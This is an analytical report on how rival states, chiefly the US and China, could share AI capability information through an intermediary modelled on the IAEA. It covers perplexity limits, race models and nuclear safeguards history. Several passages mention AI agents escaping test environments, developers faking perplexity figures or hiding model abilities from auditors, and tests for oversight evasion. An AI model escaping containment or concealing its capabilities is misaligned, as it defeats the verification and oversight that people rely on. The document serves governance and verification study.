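# Choosing an intermediary for sharing AI capability information between rival states: the IAEA model and its limits

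## What rival states would share about AI, and what an intermediary would do

The United States and China build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and neither government knows for certain how capable the other country's systems are. An intermediary would collect capability information from each side about what its AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, check it, and pass on a conclusion without the details behind it. Capability information includes test results, the computing power that developers use and serious incidents, but not the methods for building a system, which each side most wants to keep secret. The usual model for such a body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which uses accounts and inspections to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

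For now, rival states have to guess at each other's AI safety practices and capabilities. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that leaders who know nothing of the other country's testing and guardrails will assume that it has dropped safety in order to win. That assumption gives them a reason to hurry. Guesses about who is ahead could do more damage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, write that some foreign governments might attack first if they came to see American AI as a threat to their survival, even if the advantage they fear is technically impossible. But uncertainty can also help keep the peace, because a rival needs less reassurance if it doubts that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is close to one, or that Washington would use it.

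American estimates of China's AI progress show how hard it is to reassure Washington with numbers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow closely on American work. Yet Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found nobody in Washington who could say clearly how large a lead the United States would need before it slowed down. People there worry that benchmarks miss some secret Chinese advantage. Qian regards this as more a psychological problem than a measurement problem. If that is right, an intermediary's reports would reassure Washington less than its advocates hope. The reports would be most likely to help if they covered what public benchmarks cannot measure, especially systems that developers have not released.

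### From incident notices to model weights

The least revealing thing a state could share is a notice that something went wrong, for instance that an AI agent broke out of its test environment. The notice reveals that a system capable of this exists, but hardly anything about how its developers built it. In September 2026, the US government announced a direct channel with China for such notices. The parties still have to agree on terms. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reporting protocol must specify what type and size of incident counts and who learns of it.

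A list of data-centre locations gives away somewhat more. Satellites can find most of the very large sites, so the list mostly saves a rival some work. It also gives confirmed addresses to anyone planning sabotage. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors inside the buildings could learn details of the chips, their vulnerabilities and the security systems.

Rival states would also share information about compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish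 concluded that compute tracks the frontier less well than outsiders expect, because much recent progress came from better algorithms. A low compute figure therefore does not prove that a rival's model is weak. Alongside a strong test result, it also reveals how efficient the developer's methods are, which developers guard closely. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figure had a competitive downside.

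Evaluation results, the outcomes of structured tests of what a model can do, answer the rival's question more directly, but they also reveal more sensitive information. A test for help with biological or nuclear weapons draws on secret knowledge, and Sheehan notes that in some areas there is only a fine line between working out how to test for a capability and working out how to build it. Both good and poor results can be harmful to share. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a study of what unofficial US–China dialogues can safely discuss, gives the example of a country revealing that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are fragile, which would show rivals where to strike.

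The capability level of a developer's unreleased models is usually even more sensitive, because it shows where the developer will be in a few months. The most sensitive item is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model itself, rather than information about what it can do. An intermediary might want to run tests on the weights, but it could not do its job if it passed them on.

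This order is rough, because a single result from a bioweapons test may be more dangerous to share than the general capability level of an unreleased model.

### The perplexity yardstick

In late 2026, two American companies published information about their unreleased models without an intermediary. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and for proof of adequate safeguards before anyone passes each limit.

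The measure works as follows. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Testers take a text that the model has not seen, note the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms over all *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* given the tokens before it)

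Perplexity is the exponential of that average. A perplexity of 2 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The figure describes a model after pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and before reinforcement learning, which trains it to solve problems and carry out tasks.

On OpenAI's test set, drawn from its internal code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models, and that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers normally treat such perplexity curves as trade secrets. Pachocki admitted that publishing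 them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he judged shared safety measures more urgent.

Anthropic answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. The curve runs from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, as 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan doubted, however, that a limit could be based on perplexity alone, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* illustrates this with a comparison of OpenAI's models. The capability score comes from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale.

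| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit based on perplexity would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is the stronger model. The gap also appears outside OpenAI. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. It estimated that capability at constant perplexity still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). A state that tracked only the perplexity of a rival's models could therefore miss a good part of the rival's progress.

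Perplexity figures are also hard to compare, because developers use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. The figures can be faked too. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model gives probability zero to any token containing a Z, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity on text with a Z is infinite. High perplexity indicates a weak model, so this one would pass under any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training algorithms and datasets, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

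A rival state would learn little about the developer's methods from the number, but checking it could require access to nearly everything the developer wants to hide. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, which would help with comparison but not with auditing. They also observe that Pachocki's proposal does not specify an adjudicator.

### Five tasks and two ways to fail

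An adjudicator for perplexity would have five jobs, and a body may be fit for only some of them. It would collect each developer's figures and check them by running the shared test set on the actual model and looking for tricks. It would remove from its findings anything that showed how the developer built the model. It would also judge whether the model was over the agreed limit and publish the verdict, to the parties or to the world. Judging requires technical staff and enough standing to give a great power an unwelcome answer, while collecting and forwarding figures requires neither.

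An intermediary can fail through bias or leakage. Bias means that its conclusions favour one party, whether by design or because of who funds and staffs it. Leakage means that a rival obtains more than the agreed conclusion, through theft, a disloyal employee or a badly drafted report. Either failure can occur without the other. The usual way to allay suspicions of bias is to show the evidence behind a conclusion, but here that would reveal more than the parties agreed to share.

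A state's decision to share depends on how likely it thinks a leak is and how much harm a leak would do. As an invented example, suppose that a state values the reassurance from an exchange at 10 and the harm from a leak of its own data at 100, and that it gets the reassurance whether or not a leak occurs. If *p* is the chance of a leak, the expected harm is 100*p*, so the state shares only if it puts *p* below 10%. The limit rises to 50% for an incident notice if the harm from a leak is only 20, and falls to 0.1% for weights if the harm is 10,000.

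A state may also doubt the report it will receive about its rival. If *q* is the chance that the report is honest, and a dishonest report is worth nothing, sharing is worthwhile when 10*q* > 100*p*. At *q* = 70%, the limit on the chance of a leak falls from 10% to 7%. But a dishonest report may be worse than worthless, because it can persuade a state to slow down while its rival does not. If that harm is also valued at 10, the condition becomes 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > 100*p*. The limit is then 4% at *q* = 70% and zero at *q* = 50%, where no amount of security would make the exchange worthwhile. The condition must hold for both governments, each using its own estimates. If American officials put the chance of a leak at 3% and Chinese officials put it at 20%, China will refuse and no information will be exchanged.

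### When monitoring and mediation work

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use the leakage problem to explain why arms control agreements are rare even though arms races waste resources that both sides could save. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. If the least monitoring that would reassure the rival is more than the inspected state can safely accept, no agreement is possible, even when both want one.

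The argument assumes that the same inspection yields both kinds of knowledge, and that the rival can use whatever the inspector sees. In theory, an intermediary would avoid this by inspecting in detail but telling the rival only the verdict. This works only if the intermediary keeps the rest secret, so the trade-off would depend on the institution rather than on the inspection itself.

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd argues that a party to a dispute may believe a biased mediator when it would ignore a neutral one. In his model, the party does not know how ready its opponent is to fight, but the mediator does and can advise the party to make a concession. Because concessions keep the peace, a neutral mediator who wants only to prevent war has a reason to say "your opponent will fight" whether or not it is true. The party knows this and ignores the advice. The party will believe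 a mediator who shares its interests, because such a mediator would not recommend a needless concession.

With AI, a body whose sole purpose was to prevent a race would be tempted to tell each side that the other was behaving well, and each side would discount the message. Washington would more readily believe a body biased toward Washington, but Beijing would be least willing to give its data to that body, for fear of leaks. The same would be true with the roles reversed.

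Kydd's result assumes that the mediator faces no penalty for a false statement and that the listener cannot check it. The result may not apply to a mediator that has a reputation to protect or can attach evidence to its statements. An AI intermediary could therefore avoid the problem to the extent that its verdicts rest on measurements both sides can test for themselves, so the technical means of checking matter at least as much as the neutrality of the staff.

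Models of technology races cast doubt on an assumption behind both of these arguments, that accurate information is good to have. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams competing to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a fixed capability level and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's *s* is the chance that its system causes no disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is enmity.

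In the model, two teams know each other's capabilities exactly, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*, which is then its chance of winning safely. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is better when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader must keep its safety at or below that level to stay ahead. With complete enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 1, it can be entirely safe. Teams that do not know how close the race is have less reason to cut safety that far, because a cut certainly adds danger but may not change who wins. Averaged over close and lopsided races, more information increases the danger in this model.

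Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more qualified result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. As Guest and Williams summarise it, disclosure raises the danger only when "decisiveness" is high, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of being first. Armstrong and colleagues had assumed the extreme case, where the best score always wins. How decisive an AI lead would be remains an open question. Patell and Guest mention that a small lead might compound into a much larger one, in which case disclosure would raise the danger, but they also stress that it is uncertain whether any lead could overturn nuclear deterrence.

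Guest and Williams give little weight to either model, partly because both treat developers as coherent actors who maximise expected utility. They find ordinary national-security reasons for secrecy more robust, such as the possibility that a rival unsure of a country's strength will be more cautious than one who knows it. The models also leave out evidence of how seriously the other side takes safety, which matters a good deal to Sheehan. A government that learns its rival is close behind may cut corners, but it has less reason to if it learns that the rival is testing carefully. An intermediary could report on safeguards without disclosing the exact size of a lead, and the race models give some reason to prefer this when the race is close.

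### Where rivals can cooperate at least risk

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of geopolitical rivals working together on technical AI safety research: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other strategic secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They compare four areas of cooperation against these risks. Researching verification methods and writing shared protocols look less risky to them than sharing infrastructure and running joint evaluations.

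The argument for cooperating on verification is that a method can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. A technique for proving how much compute a training run used, for example, probably does not make models stronger. The main worry is sabotage, since a state that helps design the checking tool could build in a hidden flaw and later fake compliance. Open development with large rewards for finding bugs would make that harder. Protocols carry little risk because they record what all parties already know, though states may shape them to favor their own commercial interests. Shared infrastructure is riskier because a partner can divert computing resources meant for safety experiments to harmful uses.

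The low ranking of evaluations applies mostly to tests that touch on weapons. Guest and Williams count technical exchange on tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade human oversight among the safer topics, and Sheehan proposes that the two governments compare approaches to such tests. Bucknall and colleagues rank areas by risk alone and leave the benefits for others to study, so a topic may rank as safe partly because little depends on it. A good deal does depend on verification. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods for verifying nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped advance arms control agreements. American and Chinese researchers could likewise work together on tools for checking a compute or perplexity figure before either government had agreed to share one.

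## 1946–1990: How the IAEA became an inspector both Cold War blocs accepted

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to hand control of the technology to an international body. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan on 14 June. Fischer, in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, describes how far it went. An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, and one of its first tasks would be to find the world's uranium and thorium and take control of them. (Fischer helped negotiate the IAEA's Statute and then spent some 25 years on its staff, so the history is well informed but hardly detached.)

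Baruch took most of this from an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, which omitted enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, Baruch's one major change was to insist on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then work out controls.

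Moscow had good reasons to see the plan as American control under an international name. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as each part of the control system took effect. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records the Soviet complaint that Washington could meanwhile use its monopoly to force others to accept its terms. Without a veto, the Soviet Union would also have to obey majority decisions in a body where it had few friends. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946) reported that only Poland joined it in abstaining when the Commission voted on 30 December. American conduct outside the talks made matters worse. In the summer of 1946, Congress banned the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed, and the United States, Britain and Canada set out to buy nearly all the uranium mined outside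 the Soviet bloc.

Still, a fairer plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and the cables collected in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* suggest that Moscow cared mainly about how it looked in the debate. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would operate within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko concluded that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin had understood Truman would not give up the American ones.

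In June 1947 the Soviet Union went further and proposed regular reports and inspections of national nuclear programmes, including its own and America's. Fischer compares this to the system that states without nuclear weapons accepted about twenty years later. The United States and its allies rejected the proposal as too weak. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and the Commission stopped work at the end of that year.

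### What the 1957 Statute offered instead

President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in December 1953, in a much smaller form. The nuclear powers would contribute some of their bomb material to a common pool, and other countries would draw on it for peaceful uses. According to Fischer's *Looking back*, the main purpose was to shrink the American and Soviet stocks until neither side had enough for a surprise knock-out blow. By the time the IAEA opened in 1957, nobody expected such reductions soon. The agency's remaining tasks were to help countries use nuclear energy and to check that they did not use this help for military purposes.

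The IAEA's Statute, which 81 states approved in October 1956, required much less trust than Baruch's plan had. The Agency would not own a country's nuclear industry, and it would inspect only projects that it had assisted or that governments had asked it to inspect. Inspectors who found a violation would report it to the Director General, who had to pass the report to the Agency's Board of Governors. If the Board agreed, it had to inform all member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Agency could do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the offender's membership rights. Harsher measures were up to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could use the veto that Baruch had tried to remove. This arrangement came partly from a Soviet proposal that the Agency should refer questions of international security to the Council.

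One of the Statute's most important clauses was added almost by accident. Thailand, which Fischer believes was acting on an American suggestion, proposed that the Agency also apply safeguards to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asked. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected, and a drafting committee did not bother to provide for the cost. The clause later became a legal basis for inspecting the entire civilian nuclear programmes of most countries.

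The IAEA put its headquarters in Vienna rather than Geneva, Copenhagen or Rio de Janeiro. Austria had recently become neutral and lay on the border between the two blocs, and both the United States and the Soviet Union could accept it.

### Governors, money and staff

The Board of Governors holds most of the Agency's power. It approves inspection agreements and judges whether states have kept them. The Board has 35 members today. The outgoing Board names the ten countries most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of the Agency's eight regions has no country among the ten, the Board also names the most advanced country in that region. In practice, this fills 13 seats. The General Conference, where every member state has one vote, elects the other 22 members for two years, with a quota for each region.

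India devised the original version of this formula in 1956 as one of twelve countries drafting the Statute. The formula gave nine of the twelve what amounted to permanent seats and the other three a seat every other year. Each governor has one vote, and none has a veto. A simple majority decides most questions, but the budget needs two thirds. The Soviet Union could therefore lose votes on the Board, and did, but it could count on keeping its seat.

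All member states contribute to the regular budget, which funds inspections, on a scale that follows the United Nations' principles for dividing its own costs, so richer countries pay more. In 1971 the members also agreed to limit poorer members' share of inspection costs. Member states pay no fee for their own inspections, so the inspectors do not depend on their hosts for money. But they have depended a good deal on the United States, which has had more influence than its budget share and vote suggest. A handful of countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, paid for most of the research into inspection methods. Fischer (2007), in *Nuclear Safeguards*, judges that the effectiveness of the whole system has rested largely on American initiatives and support.

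The Agency hires its own inspectors rather than borrowing them from governments. The Board appoints the Director General for four years with the General Conference's approval, and the Director General proposes each inspector to the Board. Fischer reports that the Board had always approved the proposed inspectors, although governors often complained that too few came from developing countries. The Statute puts competence and integrity first in hiring and a wide geographical spread second. Staff may not take instructions from any government, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. The Statute relies mostly on those promises for enforcement.

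### Why the Soviet Union changed its mind

For the Agency's first six years, the Soviet Union, one of its two most powerful members, worked against inspections. Soviet delegates likened safeguards to a "spider's web" that would trap developing countries and stifle their science. Fischer accepts that Moscow sincerely doubted the wisdom of spreading nuclear technology. But Moscow also resented a 1958 agreement in which the United States promised to supply nuclear material and equipment to Euratom, the European Community's atomic agency, and let Euratom do its own inspecting. The agreement kept the IAEA out of most of Western Europe for almost twenty years, including West Germany, whose nuclear industry the Soviet Union distrusted most.

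Moscow had little to gain from an inspectorate that could not enter West Germany, so it sided with India and other critics of safeguards. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet backing, that the Agency do without a safeguards division for the time being, and the Board rejected the proposal by 17 votes to 6. Japan and Canada broke the deadlock the next year by asking the Agency to safeguard a small Japanese research reactor and its Canadian fuel. The Board approved its first general rules in 1961, over Soviet and Indian opposition. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a Norwegian research reactor.

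In June 1963 the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend safeguards to large reactors and told a startled Board that Moscow had always regarded safeguards as the Agency's most important task. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French negotiator of the Statute, attributed the change to the thaw between the superpowers after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fischer adds that the Soviet Union had seen China become an enemy after helping it towards a bomb, but he has no doubt that the underlying cause was West Germany's growing nuclear programme. His explanation fits what happened in 1966, when Poland and Czechoslovakia offered to put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards if West Germany would do the same.

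With both superpowers' support, the safeguards system grew quickly. The Agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states in mid-1964, and its Board had approved agreements with 32 by mid-1970. Many of these agreements replaced American inspections of American exports with IAEA inspections. Nearly all the countries buying from the United States objected at first, because they knew the American inspectors and feared that the IAEA might send someone from a hostile country, but they gave in because they needed the fuel. Even states that had agreed to inspection in principle did not automatically find an international body easier to trust than a powerful supplier.

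The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, turned the superpowers' common interest into law. It recognised five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state that joined had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. A committee open to every IAEA member wrote the standard terms for these safeguards in eight months, finishing in March 1971. Some NATO countries had worried about a Hungarian scientist, Bruno Straub, chairing it, but in Fischer's view he did an outstanding job.

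The United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side in the committee. They and most of Eastern Europe wanted inspectors to have extensive access, while West Germany, Japan and their partners, whose industries would be inspected, wanted limits. The two superpowers could agree on strict inspections largely because neither was obliged to accept them.

### A comprehensive safeguards agreement, step by step

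The committee's text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for every comprehensive safeguards agreement. It defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and deterring states from diversion through the risk that inspectors will catch them early.

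A state must first send the Agency a list of all nuclear material that falls under safeguards, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The list does not include uranium still in mines or ore-processing plants.

The state then describes each plant's purpose, capacity and layout, and how material moves through it. For a new plant, it must do this before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors may visit to check that the building matches the description. The Agency uses the description to divide the plant into material balance areas and to choose where to measure. A material balance area is a zone where everything that enters and leaves can be measured.

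From then on the state keeps accounts of its nuclear material. Operators record every delivery, shipment and loss in each area, and the state reports each month's changes to the Agency within 30 days. Operators also periodically count and measure all the material present, and the state sends the Agency a balance.

Inspectors check these accounts on site by comparing the reports with the plant's records, taking samples, making their own measurements and testing the instruments. On routine visits they may go only to the agreed measuring points. They must give a week's notice at most plants and 24 hours at those handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, though they can make some visits unannounced.

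The agreement also limits inspectors' time. For a plant that handles plutonium, the maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days a year, where *E* is the number of kilograms the plant holds or processes annually, whichever is greater. A plant processing 8,000 kg would get at most about 2,700 inspector-days, equivalent to nine inspectors working there full-time if each works the 300 days a year that the agreement assumes. If the accounts and the state's explanations are not good enough, the Agency can ask for a special inspection, which may extend to other places. This requires the state's agreement unless the Board decides that access is urgent and essential.

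Between visits, the Agency uses seals and cameras to monitor material that inspectors have already measured. It then evaluates the evidence and reports its conclusions to the state for each material balance area. Today it also draws conclusions for the country as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes roughly yearly reviews that compare the state's own reports with inspection results and outside information such as news articles, scientific papers and tips from other governments.

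The Director General reports problems to the Board. After giving the state every reasonable chance to provide reassurance, the Board can act if it finds that the Agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board does not have to prove that the state diverted anything, so a state that obstructs inspectors can end up before the Security Council even if nobody ever finds the missing material.

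### How much plutonium can go missing

A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a country could make a first bomb. The IAEA sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. To see whether that much has disappeared, accountants calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the amount that should be in a plant according to its records, minus the amount found in a physical count. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg. Its records then show 600 kg. If the count finds 590 kg, the MUF is 10 kg, more than enough for a bomb.

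But that result may mean nothing, because no plant can measure its material perfectly. Plutonium is hard to measure in a reprocessing plant, which extracts it from used reactor fuel, because most of it is dissolved in liquid and some sticks to pipes and tanks. If the measurement error is 1% of the 8,000 kg that passes through in a year, the standard error of the MUF is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A discrepancy of 10 kg would be too small to distinguish from measurement error.

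How much a state could steal without being detected depends on the measurement error. Suppose the Agency raises an alarm only when the material unaccounted for (MUF) is so large that measurement error alone would produce it 5% of the time. With a standard error of 80 kg, the threshold is about 132 kg. If the state steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm rises from 5% to roughly 6%. The chance reaches 95% only if the state takes about 263 kg, enough for more than thirty bombs.

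Better measurement helps but is not enough by itself. In 1967 ten inspectors tested the accounting method at a reprocessing plant in West Valley, New York, and the material unaccounted for came to less than 0.3% of what went through. At the larger plant, an error of 0.3% would still be 24 kg, or three significant quantities. To detect the loss of one significant quantity with the same 95% confidence, the error would have to be about 0.03%. Counting every month would shrink the error for each period, because less material passes through in a month, but the plant would have to interrupt its work more often. A thief could also still avoid detection by taking a small amount each month.

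A seal shows whether someone has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents. If the seal is intact, they can accept the earlier figure without measuring again. Cameras and radiation monitors can catch someone moving material by an unusual route, even when the amount is too small to show up in the accounts. The model agreement calls accounting the measure of "fundamental importance" and treats these devices as an important complement. They may be nearly sufficient for a sealed store, but they cannot make up for poor measurements in a plant full of flowing liquid. When a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors have to go back to counting the material.

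The definition of a significant quantity also affects how often inspectors visit. By 1981 France had delivered 12.3 kg of highly enriched uranium for Iraq's new Tamuz 1 reactor, about half the amount needed for a bomb, and the IAEA was inspecting twice a year. Iraq had more such fuel from the Soviet Union at another reactor. Together the two stocks were enough for one weapon. According to Fischer, that would have justified at least four to twelve inspections a year, but the Agency set its schedule for each reactor separately. Israel did not trust the inspections and bombed Tamuz 1 in June 1981. Fischer believes that inspectors and the French engineers on site would have noticed any attempt to make plutonium there, but concedes that Iraq did intend to build a bomb.

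All these methods apply to material that a state has declared, or that leaves a declared plant. They give little protection against a secret plant with its own supply of material. The IAEA tried to fix this weakness in the 1990s with the Additional Protocol.

### The clauses that made inspection tolerable

Governments that agreed to inspections worried about spies. Nuclear plants were among the most advanced factories in the world, and West Germany and Japan, which had the most to lose commercially, would have to open theirs to inspectors while their American, British and French competitors did not. The model agreement contains several provisions meant to ease these concerns.

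The Agency must protect every commercial and industrial secret it learns. It may not share what it finds with any other state, company or person, except that the Board and the responsible staff may receive specific information they need to do their jobs. The Agency can publish even summary figures on a country's nuclear material only if the Board and the states concerned approve. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, the state can insist that inspectors study the documents on its premises, so that no copy goes to Vienna.

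A state can also ask for a special material balance area around a secret step in a process. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out, without needing to know what happens in between. This simple information barrier works because plutonium that enters a room must either leave it or still be there. People who want to count AI chips as the IAEA counts uranium hope to use the same reasoning, but it does not apply to an AI model's abilities, which can improve inside the room without anything going in.

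States are also protected by the right to refuse individual inspectors. The Director General sends the state each candidate's name, nationality and qualifications, and the state has 30 days to answer. If it rejects the candidate, or withdraws its consent years later, the Agency must propose someone else. State officials may accompany inspectors as long as they do not delay them. A state can use its right of refusal to keep out suspected spies, but just as easily to keep out skilled inspectors. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General's only remedy is to complain to the Board, and the agreement does not specify how many refusals are too many.

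The secrecy rules have not worked perfectly either. Each year the Agency gives its member states a confidential report on how inspections went and what problems arose. Fischer writes that the report has often leaked, and that critics have quoted it selectively to discredit safeguards. These leaks are less serious than the theft of a reactor design, but they show that a confidential report is hard to protect once dozens of governments have it.

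### The superpowers checked each other

The NPT requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards. In 1967, while the treaty was still being negotiated, Japan and the European Community members without nuclear weapons objected to this rule, partly because it put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The United States responded with a voluntary offer to open civilian plants of its own to inspection. The US State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* dates from 1977 and took effect in 1980. The other four nuclear-weapon states also made offers. China joined the IAEA late because the government in Taiwan had held the Chinese seat until 1971. Beijing decided to join in 1983 and did so in 1984.

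Under a voluntary offer, the nuclear-weapon state lists the plants that the IAEA may inspect, leaving out weapons factories and military stocks. The inspections somewhat reduce the unfairness to other countries' industries, and the Agency may learn something from them about a new type of plant. But a rival learns almost nothing from them about the state's arsenal.

To monitor each other's weapons, the Americans and Soviets relied on their own national technical means, mainly satellites and the interception of signals. In their arms control agreements of 1972, they promised not to interfere with each other's. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines well enough, but they cannot see inside a factory. On-site inspection became possible only with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a whole class of missiles. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett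 and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the United States set up an On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out the inspections. The agency trained American inspectors for work in the Soviet Union and escorted Soviet inspectors around American sites.

The START I treaty, which the two countries signed in 1991, went further. Each side's inspectors monitored some of the other's facilities around the clock and could examine every vehicle big enough to hide a banned item. They could also visit suspicious sites at short notice. Complaints went to a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts, which met in private and could decide only by consensus.

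This arrangement needed no intermediary, so neither government had to worry about a biased one, but each learned whatever its inspectors saw. The superpowers accepted this because their inspectors were mostly counting large objects, and they could count missiles without learning how the warheads worked. The arrangement also depended on relations between the two governments. In 2022 Russia stopped inspections under a later treaty, New START, and in 2023 it suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine.

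During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept the IAEA away from their weapons and used their own inspectors to check each other. An AI intermediary between the United States and China would do a job that neither superpower gave the IAEA.

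## 1991–2003: Intelligence agencies and the inspectors in Iraq

### What the inspectors missed

The IAEA's accounts of nuclear material could not reveal a secret plant with its own supply of uranium, and in 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had several. They had been visiting the nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha for years to check two reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council's Resolution 687 let them go anywhere in the country. They found that Iraqi scientists had been separating plutonium and enriching uranium in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Iraq had also built or begun larger plants elsewhere, including one for developing and making nuclear weapons.

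*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) shows how much of this Iraq could hide without breaking the reporting rules. Iraq violated its safeguards agreement by concealing nuclear material. But it had no duty to report the 100 tons or more of uranium concentrate it produced itself, because the material was not yet pure enough for the rules to apply. It also didn't have to report workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, because the workshops held no uranium. It had no firm duty to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the building might be almost finished.

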